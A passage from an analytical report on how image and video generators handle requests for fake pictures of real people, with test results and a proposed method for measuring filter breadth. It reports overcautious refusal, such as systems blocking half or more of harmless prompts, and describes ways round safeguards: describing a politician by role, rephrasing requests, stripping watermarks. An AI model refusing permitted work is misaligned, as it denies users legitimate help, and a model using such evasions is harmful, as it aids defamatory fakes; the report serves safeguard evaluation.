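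Attending a protest is legal, so the test mainly measured whether each generator would draw the person. Grok put all fifteen people at a protest, but that doesn't establish that it would also show them throwing bricks. Sora's strict rule on likeness also worked fairly well against fake images of celebrities committing crimes, since it was unlikely to show a crime by someone it refused to draw at all.

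Google's Nano Banana Pro had no such rule when NewsGuard, an American company that tracks false information, tested it soon after its release. Chomnalez and Rubinson (2025), in *Google’s New AI Image Generator Is a Misinformation Superspreader*, asked it to illustrate 30 false claims that had circulated online. It illustrated all 30 on the first attempt, including nine that involved public figures such as Trump and Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky.

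In February 2026, NewsGuard tested requests closer to an accusation by asking three generators for photographs of five politicians with Jeffrey Epstein, the convicted sex offender who died in 2019. The Star's *AI tools fabricate Epstein images ‘in seconds’, study says* (2026) reports that Grok produced all five. Google's Gemini refused to show Trump but produced images of the other four, Benjamin Netanyahu, Emmanuel Macron, Zelensky and Keir Starmer. ChatGPT produced none.

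Most of these pictures showed no crime. The politicians were at parties, on a private jet or relaxing on a beach, and the implied accusation depends on viewers knowing who Epstein was. ChatGPT seems to have detected that implication, because it responded that it couldn't show real people in scenes that implied sexual abuse. A filter that looked only for forbidden acts would not have blocked the beach scenes.

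Gemini's refusal is harder to explain. Google's generators had drawn Trump in both earlier tests. The refusal may have depended on the combination of Trump and Epstein, or Google may have changed its rules. The refusal wasn't a check for falsehood, since real photographs of the two men together exist and Gemini produced the other four images.

### Accusations without a face

A forged newspaper page can accuse a councillor of theft without picturing them. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *False Claims, Credible Images*, tested how four current image generators handle this kind of forgery. They collected 1,000 claims that people had checked and found false, with 100 in each of ten subjects, including crime. They requested each claim in ten formats, such as a newspaper page, a television news screen, a social media post and a documentary photograph.

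OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored how convincingly each picture presented the claim, and only a five, the highest score, counted as a success. The researchers separately asked the generators whether the claims were true. The table shows the results for plain requests, with no attempt to evade the safeguards.

| Generator | All claims | Crime claims | Documentary photographs | Claims it called false when asked |
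|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-2 | 77% | 74% | 24% | 100% |
| Nano Banana 2 | 56% | 54% | 18% | 100% |
| Grok Imagen 2.0 | 89% | 95% | 75% | 58% |
| Seedream 5.0 Flash | 73% | 76% | 23% | 46% |

The generators' average success rate was about 75% for crime and 74% for all subjects, so there is no sign that the companies had added much protection against false reports of crimes. But the crime category also includes claims about investigations and general public safety, so the 75% isn't a success rate for accusing named people.

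Ye and colleagues take the low rates for documentary photographs as a sign of better safeguards. A simpler explanation is that a photograph can't easily show a name, a date or what happened before, whereas a headline can state a claim completely. GPT-Image-2 and Seedream averaged just under four out of five for these photographs, and Nano Banana 2 averaged slightly over four. A four means that the picture clearly supports the claim with minor weaknesses, so many of the pictures counted as failures may have been convincing enough to cause trouble.

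The last column suggests that lack of knowledge isn't the main problem for GPT-Image-2 and Nano Banana 2, which called every claim false when asked but still illustrated most of them. Ye and colleagues conclude that the safeguards screen pictures for what they depict, not for the claims they convey. A newspaper page contains no nudity or blood, and a page of text may contain no face, so most of the usual filters have nothing to detect.

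As a defence, the researchers propose instructing the generator to check the claim against its own knowledge first, and to refuse if the claim is false or can't be verified. With this instruction, the share of attempts that failed to produce a fully convincing fake ranged from 36% on Grok to 93% on Nano Banana 2. It could help the councillor, because the generator could not verify the bribery claim. But a local newspaper that wanted to illustrate a real bribery conviction from last week would probably be refused too. The instruction also exempts explicitly fictional or satirical content, which brings back the problem of taking the user's word for it.

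### Fakes of real people in circulation

Fake pictures of arrests are older than the current generators. In March 2023, as Trump faced possible criminal charges, fake pictures of police in riot gear tackling him spread online, Fortune (2023) reported. In 2024, the Centre for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, tested Midjourney and ChatGPT with prompts about Biden, Trump and three European leaders. Midjourney's safeguards failed in 40% of cases and ChatGPT's in about 3%, according to Dawn. One of the pictures showed Biden being arrested.

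More recent cases involve less famous people. In February 2026, Facebook users shared AI-generated pictures of the arrest of Dezi Freeman, an Australian fugitive suspected of killing two police officers. Lee (2026) reports in *Arrest photos of fugitive Dezi are AI-generated fakes* that police had not arrested him and strongly believed he was dead. Since Freeman was already a suspect, the fake arrest misled people more about the investigation than about him.

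The invented part of an image can be even smaller. In January 2026, the Trump administration shared a realistic altered photograph that showed the civil rights lawyer Nekima Levy Armstrong crying after her arrest, according to Fortune (2026). A rule against fake arrests would have been hard to apply, because the arrest was real and the alteration was to her expression.

The fake Epstein pictures reached a larger audience. Several appeared to show Epstein with Mamdani, by then New York's mayor, and Mamdani's mother, the film-maker Mira Nair. They received millions of views on X. NDTV's *AI, Manipulated Images Falsely Link Some US Politicians With Epstein* reports that the conspiracy theorist Alex Jones shared one in a post with more than 1.5 million views and claimed that Grok had called it real. Fact-checkers found Google's invisible watermark in the pictures, which helped to expose them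 as fakes, but only after people had spread them widely.

View counts don't measure how many people believed the pictures or thought worse of Mamdani afterwards. Fact-checkers also look into fakes that have already spread, so their reports over-represent famous victims. A fake that only the councillor's neighbours see could harm the councillor more than one with a million views harms a mayor, but it would be much less likely to appear in these reports.

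### Invented people and events

In NewsGuard's first test of Sora 2, reported in *OpenAI’s Sora* (Rubinson and Chomnalez, 2025), the model produced videos for 16 of 20 false claims, or 80%. The analysts used the most recent false claims in NewsGuard's database, skipping six about named public officials because OpenAI's policy already ruled those out. Sora 2 made 11 of the videos on the first attempt and the other five after the analysts rephrased the request up to twice. If they had included the six claims about officials and Sora 2 had refused them all, the rate would have been 62%.

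Some of the 16 were fabricated crimes. In one, a Moldovan election official destroyed ballots marked for a pro-Russian party. The official was invented, so no likeness filter applied and no individual could complain that their likeness had been used. The video still depicted fraud at a real institution where real officials worked.

The analysts also tried to get videos of public figures by describing them instead of naming them. Sora refused requests that named Zelensky, but on 10 October it accepted one that identified him by his role, and made videos of a lookalike in military-style clothes outside a large villa. The same request failed on several accounts five and six days later, so OpenAI may have closed the gap. Similar descriptions of Trump and Musk also failed. Sora therefore protected these three men fairly well, but it remained easy to use for false claims about unnamed people.

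Sora refused to generate videos of four false claims, including one that the National Guard had pepper-sprayed left-wing protesters. Yet NewsGuard found three Sora videos, with millions of views in total, that people cited as evidence of police doing something similar. Whoever made them may have described the scene without mentioning the false claim, which would have given a filter less to flag.

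The New York Times found a similar pattern in its own tests, according to Tech Digest's summary. Sora blocked graphic violence and unauthorised depictions of famous people, but it produced convenience store robberies and home intrusions. Such scenes would be ordinary in a television drama, but they become false evidence when somebody adds the name of a real shop or street.

A generator can also add a real person nobody asked for. When Chomnalez and Rubinson asked Nano Banana Pro for a television news report, it included a real presenter, Nicolle Wallace. In another test, they asked for a post by the chief executive of the restaurant chain Cracker Barrel, and it supplied her name, Julie Masino. A filter that checked only the prompt for names would have missed both women, so a likeness rule has to cover the finished picture too.

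Viewers don't reliably notice when the people in a video are invented. Sora users made fake interviews about food stamps, the American benefit for buying groceries, and Fox News at first covered some of them as real (WBUR, 2025). The New York Times analysed more than 3,000 comments on one such TikTok video and found that nearly two thirds treated it as genuine (The Star, 2025). That share is only a rough guide to what viewers believed, because people who comment may be more easily fooled than those who don't, and the newspaper used AI to help classify the comments.

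Asking a chatbot whether a video is AI-generated doesn't help much once the visible watermark is gone. NewsGuard removed the watermark from one Sora video in about four minutes with a free tool. When Chomnalez and Marchl (2026) gave three chatbots Sora videos without watermarks, Grok failed to identify them as AI-generated in 95% of cases, ChatGPT in 92.5% and Gemini in 78%.

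## How can the breadth of a safeguard be measured?

The cleanest way to test whether a character filter also protects real people would be to build a filter and run it on an open generator, because no company lets outsiders switch off its filters. A university lab could probably afford this, and most of the parts already exist in published work.

### An experiment with characters only

The tester might list 100 characters and train a filter on 50 of them. Testing it on the other 50 would show whether the filter had learned something about characters in general or had only memorised the training examples. The tester would keep celebrities, private people, voices and fabricated crimes out of the training. The tester would also have to avoid using them to choose the threshold, because adjusting it until the filter does well on celebrities in effect trains the filter on them.

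The harmless training examples need to be chosen as carefully as the forbidden ones. If the allowed group contains only ordinary photographs, the filter may learn to let faces through. The fairest approach is probably to train one version with photographs of people in the allowed group and one without, and to publish both results.

Each held-out group also needs a suitable kind of request. A tester can ask for celebrities by name, but has to upload photographs of private people, with their permission, because the model can't draw them otherwise. A useful voice test would train the filter on clips of characters speaking, then give it recordings of real people talking normally. Characters played by actors with visible faces need a separate row in the results, because if a filter trained on Katniss Everdeen catches Jennifer Lawrence, the average for celebrities rises without anyone else being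 protected.

The requests should come in sets that differ only in their subject. One set might show Pikachu, Tom Cruise, a volunteer and an invented man each eating noodles at the same street stall. The invented man is the control, and blocking him is always a mistake because nobody owns his face. If the scenes differed, a filter that reacted to the scene could seem to be reacting to the person, as may have happened with the politicians in *T2I-RiskyPrompt*. Tests of fabricated acts should instead keep the person the same and change the act, so the councillor either shakes the builder's hand or takes an envelope of cash from him.

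The generator then runs every request twice with the same random seed, once with the filter off and once with it on. If the filter only blocks pictures, the generator makes the same picture both times, so any difference in the output comes from the filter. Concept erasure and prompt rewriting change the picture itself, which makes the comparison noisier.

### A worked example

Let *b* be the share of requests that produce the protected subject with the filter off, and *a* the share with it on. The reduction *r* is the part of the problem that the filter removes, and the transfer *T* compares the reduction for people with the reduction for characters:

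$$r=1-\frac{a}{b}\qquad\qquad T=\frac{r_{\text{people}}}{r_{\text{characters}}}$$

All the figures in this table are invented.

| Requests | Characters: off → on | Reduction | Celebrities: off → on | Reduction | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With names | 80% → 8% | 0.90 | 60% → 48% | 0.20 | 22% |
| With descriptions only | 60% → 45% | 0.25 | 10% → 9% | 0.10 | 40% |

With names, the filter removes 90% of the characters and 20% of the celebrities, so about 22% of its effect transfers to celebrities. Comparing the drops in percentage points would give 12 divided by 72, or 17%. This would understate the transfer, because the model drew only 60% of the celebrities without the filter, so their rate could not have fallen by 72 points.

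In the second row, where users describe the subject instead of naming it, the filter lets most of the characters through and does almost nothing for celebrities, yet the transfer rises to 40%. It rises because the reduction for characters has fallen so far that the small reduction for celebrities is now a larger share of it. A company that published only the transfer would therefore get its better score on the requests where its filter failed. A report has to give both reductions alongside the transfer, and in this example they show that the filter works mainly when users name the subject.

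### A filter that blocks everything

A filter that refuses every request is useless, yet its transfer is 100%, because it has a reduction of 1 for characters, celebrities, voices and crimes. Less extreme filters can also get part of their breadth by refusing requests indiscriminately, and we can measure how much using the requests for the invented man.

Suppose the filter in the example also blocks 15% of the requests for him. Call this share of harmless requests *h*. The reduction beyond this general blocking is:

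$$r'=1-\frac{1-r}{1-h}$$

For characters, *r′* is 0.88, only slightly lower than before. For celebrities it drops from 0.20 to 0.06, and the transfer falls from 22% to about 7%. Most of the apparent protection for celebrities was a tendency to block pictures of people in general. That tendency still protects Tom Cruise, because it blocks pictures of him too. But a company that receives complaints about blocked pictures of the invented man will probably loosen the filter, and Cruise will then lose that protection.

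*OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on this trade-off in image generators. It contains 4,600 harmless prompts that look risky and 1,785 harmful ones, in nine categories. One example of a harmless prompt is a request for a tutorial on destroying infrastructure with fireworks in the video game *Minecraft*. One category covers copyright in general, and two cover private information, one about individuals and the other about organisations. None covers the likeness of public figures, so the benchmark can't measure the over-refusal that a celebrity filter causes.

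The table shows the share of prompts that each system refused.

| System | Copyright: harmless | Copyright: harmful | Individual privacy: harmless | Individual privacy: harmful | All nine: harmless | All nine: harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 through ChatGPT | 47.0% | 72.0% | 88.0% | 93.0% | 51.7% | 76.3% |
| DALL·E 3 through the developer interface | 5.5% | 34.5% | 7.5% | 55.0% | 18.5% | 57.2% |
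| FLUX1.1 Pro | 3.0% | 11.5% | 14.5% | 10.0% | 35.9% | 54.6% |
| Imagen 3 | 9.5% | 14.5% | 36.0% | 58.5% | 29.1% | 48.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.0% | 3.0% |

A safeguard's breadth can't be judged from harmful prompts alone. DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT refused harmful prompts far more often than the other systems, but it also refused half of the harmless ones. On individual privacy, it refused both kinds at nearly the same rate. Across the systems and categories, safety and over-refusal rose together, with a rank correlation of 0.898. The developer version of DALL·E 3 came closest to being an exception.

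In the individual privacy category, a safeguard for real people may also have covered characters. One of the harmless prompts that Cheng and colleagues print asks for a picture of James Bond's driving record, which is harmless because Bond doesn't exist. If many of the other harmless prompts are similar, ChatGPT's 88% refusal rate means that a rule about real people's private information also blocked requests about fictional people. But Bond is also a protected character, so a copyright filter could have blocked that prompt instead.

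These rates overstate the over-refusal that ordinary users experience, because the researchers deliberately kept prompts that another model, Chameleon, often refused. The figures are useful for comparing systems, but measuring the over-refusal rate for everyday requests would require a sample of those requests.

### Tests that train on one thing and measure another

Researchers have already run parts of the held-out experiment, mostly with categories such as violence and hate. The studies differ in how similar the test material is to the training material. *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) keeps the two close. It uses 21 harmful concepts, such as a burning cross, that were absent from training but belong to the seven categories in the training data. The equivalent here would be to train on Pikachu and test on Mario.

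*Latent Guard* (Liu, Khakzar and colleagues, 2024) describes a filter that compares each prompt with a checklist of forbidden concepts, using embeddings trained so that a prompt lands near any concept it contains. The researchers trained it on 578 concepts and tested it on 145 others, which they added to the checklist before the test. It sorted harmful prompts from harmless ones with 86.8% accuracy for the old concepts and 86.7% for the new ones, and with about 82% accuracy for both when synonyms replaced the forbidden words. Because the new concepts were on the checklist, these similar scores don't show that protection transfers to unlisted concepts. The filter can protect a new name without retraining, such as that of a newly elected American president (the researchers' example), but someone has to add the name to the checklist first.

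Liu and colleagues also shortened the checklist, which is a better test of transfer. On prompts from an outside collection, accuracy fell from 79.4% with the full list to 60.0% with half of it and 54.8% with a tenth. An ordinary classifier that they trained on the same data without a checklist reached 73.7%. A filter that has learned what harmful prompts have in common may therefore transfer better than one that compares prompts with a list, although the list-based filter is more accurate when its list is complete.

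Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe*, studied pictures that become harmful only when two innocent things appear together, such as a syringe and white powder. They collected 51 such pairs and trained two image detectors on them in two ways. In one, training and testing used the same pairs with different prompts. In the other, half of the pairs appeared only in testing. The last column shows the share of the improvement that carried over to unseen pairs, calculated from their figures.

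| Detector | Harmful pictures caught before training | Caught, pairs seen in training | Caught, unseen pairs | Improvement carried over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiHeaded | 21.5% | 90.6% | 68.3% | 68% |
| PerspectiveVision | 24.7% | 84.9% | 69.9% | 75% |

Transfer of two thirds to three quarters is high, but the pairs all come from the same six kinds of harm, so an unseen pair may closely resemble one from training. Some of the breadth also came from false alarms, since MultiHeaded's combined score on unseen pairs implies that only about half of the pictures it flagged were harmful.

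The widest gap between what a model was trained to refuse and what it was tested on comes from a study of text. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) trained the language model Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation. On three general collections of harmful requests, unsafe answers fell from 26.26% to 0.14%. But the model also began to refuse 74% of a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, up from 2%. The researchers say they can't separate transfer of the safeguard from this increase in unnecessary refusals.

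They also made refusals more precise by training on pairs of prompts much like those in the proposed experiment. The prompts in each pair share a political topic, but one asks for manipulation and the other for something harmless. In a held-out set, this training cut refusals of harmless prompts from 32.94% to 4.16%, while refusals of harmful ones fell only from 91.88% to 87.72%. A character filter trained on similar pairs would annoy fewer users, but it might also lose whatever accidental protection it had given to real people.

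Refusal may spread so easily between harmful topics because models represent harm partly through a general signal. *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* (2026) reports such a signal in three language models, along with separate signals for particular categories. Training that strengthens the general signal should affect many categories at once. Safeguards for characters are less likely to spread this way, because a picture of Pikachu eating noodles isn't harmful in any general sense. A filter has to learn to recognize Pikachu as somebody's property, which has little to do with violence or manipulation and probably little to do with protecting real people such as Tom Cruise.

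Text filters built for general safety also do badly on the kind of harm closest to impersonation. *Poly-Guard* (2025) reports that, on a test based on Instagram's rules, these filters had an average F1 score of 0.715 for hate speech and 0.273 for misrepresenting one's identity. The F1 score combines missed cases and false alarms, and its maximum is 1.

None of these studies trains a safeguard on characters and tests it on real people, and no published work appears to have done so. Two papers on concept erasure came close. In October 2026, Chatthee and colleagues erased Mickey Mouse and R2-D2 from a model and, separately, Barack Obama and Rihanna. After erasing a celebrity, they checked the effect on 50 other celebrities. After erasing a character, they checked only ordinary scenes, explaining that "no standardized set of semantically comparable concepts is available". Testing the model without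 Mickey Mouse on the same list of 50 celebrities would have shown directly whether erasing a character also affects real people.

In tests by Upman and colleagues, erasing three characters instead of one hardly increased the effect on pictures of legislators. When they erased Mickey and SpongeBob as well as Snoopy, the change in those pictures, measured by Fréchet distance, rose from 5.3 to 5.6 with their own method and from 66 to 70 with the older MACE.

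### Models that can't draw the person

In the comparison of fourteen image generators, many of the failures to produce Daniel Craig may be due to weak drawing ability. Zhang and colleagues measured how much this weakness can make a model look safer. Stable Diffusion 1.4 avoided the harmful combination of two objects for 58.5% of their prompts, compared with only 1.6% for the newer FLUX.1, but it drew both objects for fewer than half of the prompts. When the researchers counted only pictures that contained both objects, the rate fell to 14.7% for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 0.9% for FLUX.1.

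Their correction must be changed to work for likenesses. A picture of a syringe is harmless without the powder, but a recognisable picture of Tom Cruise is already the forbidden result. Leaving out every picture without him would therefore leave out every success of the filter. The tester has to use the run with the filter off to find out whom the model can draw. The reduction *r* does this by dividing by *b*. When *b* is small, as with the described celebrities in the example, very few pictures remain to be counted.

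### Small samples

Some of the video success rates compared earlier come from samples of about 20 attempts, so they are imprecise. Thirteen successes in 20 attempts is a rate of 65%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 43% to 82%. Likewise, a character filter that blocks none of 20 celebrity pictures could still have a long-run blocking rate of up to about 16%.

Running each request with and without the filter, using the same seed, makes the estimated reduction much more precise. Suppose the invented example used 100 celebrity requests, and the number of pictures showing the celebrity fell from 60 to 48. If the tester generated new pictures for the second run, this fall would be compatible with any reduction from slightly below zero to roughly 0.38, so the filter might have had no effect. With the same seeds, the tester knows that the filter blocked 12 of the 60 pictures that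 showed the celebrity, and the interval narrows to between 0.12 and 0.32.

The number of people tested matters as much as the number of pictures. If the 100 requests cover only five celebrities, all 12 blocked pictures might show Jennifer Lawrence, and the filter would have protected only one actress with a famous role. The tester should request a few pictures each of many people, and calculate the confidence interval by resampling people instead of pictures.

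### Judges that see whom they expect

Measuring breadth requires a tool to detect whether each picture shows the protected subject, and the usual tools are not equally accurate for characters and people. Moon and colleagues used a face detector with a reported accuracy of 98% for celebrities and a vision-language model that was right about 83% of the time on Disney characters. Suppose the tool for characters detects every character that is present but also reports one in 10% of the pictures without any. In the invented example, the measured share of pictures showing the character would then fall from 82% to 17% instead of from 80% to 8%, and the measured reduction would be 0.79 instead of 0.90. If the tool for celebrities made no mistakes, this error alone would raise the measured transfer from 22% to 25%.

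A face matcher's threshold can also affect the result. A tester can choose the threshold using photographs of people outside the experiment, then also report the results at a stricter and a looser threshold. If the measured transfer changes much between thresholds, it depends on what counts as a likeness. The celebrity detector can't identify the volunteers, so the tester has to match the generated pictures of them against the photographs they supplied.

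*Mandela-Bench* (Bao, Gao et al., 2026) replaced the public figure's face in famous photographs with an invented one and asked 36 vision-language models who was in the picture. Six models named the original person at least half of the time, and the worst did so in 72.7% of its answers. When shown only the faces, Kimi-K3 told the replacement from the original in 55 of 119 cases. It still judged the complete photograph authentic in 35 of those 55, so the setting evidently influenced the answer more than the face did.

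The results from Bao and colleagues support the worry that a judge may name the person it expects to see, but the researchers used photographs that the models probably knew from training. A new picture of a man at a noodle stall has no famous original, so the error may be less likely there. The risk is greater when a request places someone in familiar surroundings. If a rewriting step turns a president into an anonymous man behind the desk in the Oval Office, the judge may still identify him as the president and count a working safeguard as a failure.

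Cropping the picture to the face removes most of those clues, but also the background and clothes that might help a human viewer recognise the person, so the tester could score both versions. Giving the judge pictures of invented people in the same settings would show how often it names somebody who isn't there. Withholding the prompt from the judge, as Hoag and colleagues did, also helps. Cheng and colleagues reasonably gave their judges the prompt, because a breach of privacy may be invisible without it, but in a test of likeness the name in the prompt would suggest the answer.

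### Products that change

An open model stays the same, but a commercial one can change between a test of characters and a later test of celebrities, as OpenAI's quick changes to Sora 2 showed. Even on the same day, products with the same name may have different safeguards, as the two versions of DALL·E 3 did. Cheng and colleagues suspect that both versions used the same filters and that OpenAI applied a stricter policy in ChatGPT, but they couldn't confirm it.

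A tester can limit the effect of changes during the test by sending all the requests in random order within a short period, so that any change affects every category alike. Repeating a fixed set of requests at the start and the end would reveal a large change. Neither step replaces the run with the filter off, which only the company can do. The company could run the whole experiment privately and publish the rates without revealing how the filter works.

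### What a credible report should state

- What the developer trained the filter on, including the harmless examples, and how the developer chose the threshold.
- Which groups the developer held out, with separate results for celebrities, private people, voices, fabricated acts and actors known for a role.
- The occurrence rate for each group with the filter off and on, beside any transfer ratio.
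- The same rates for names, descriptions and altered pictures.
- The share of matching harmless requests that the filter blocked.
- The number of people as well as requests, with confidence intervals.
- How the judge worked and how often it was wrong on pictures with known answers.
- The product version, the way the tester reached it and the dates.
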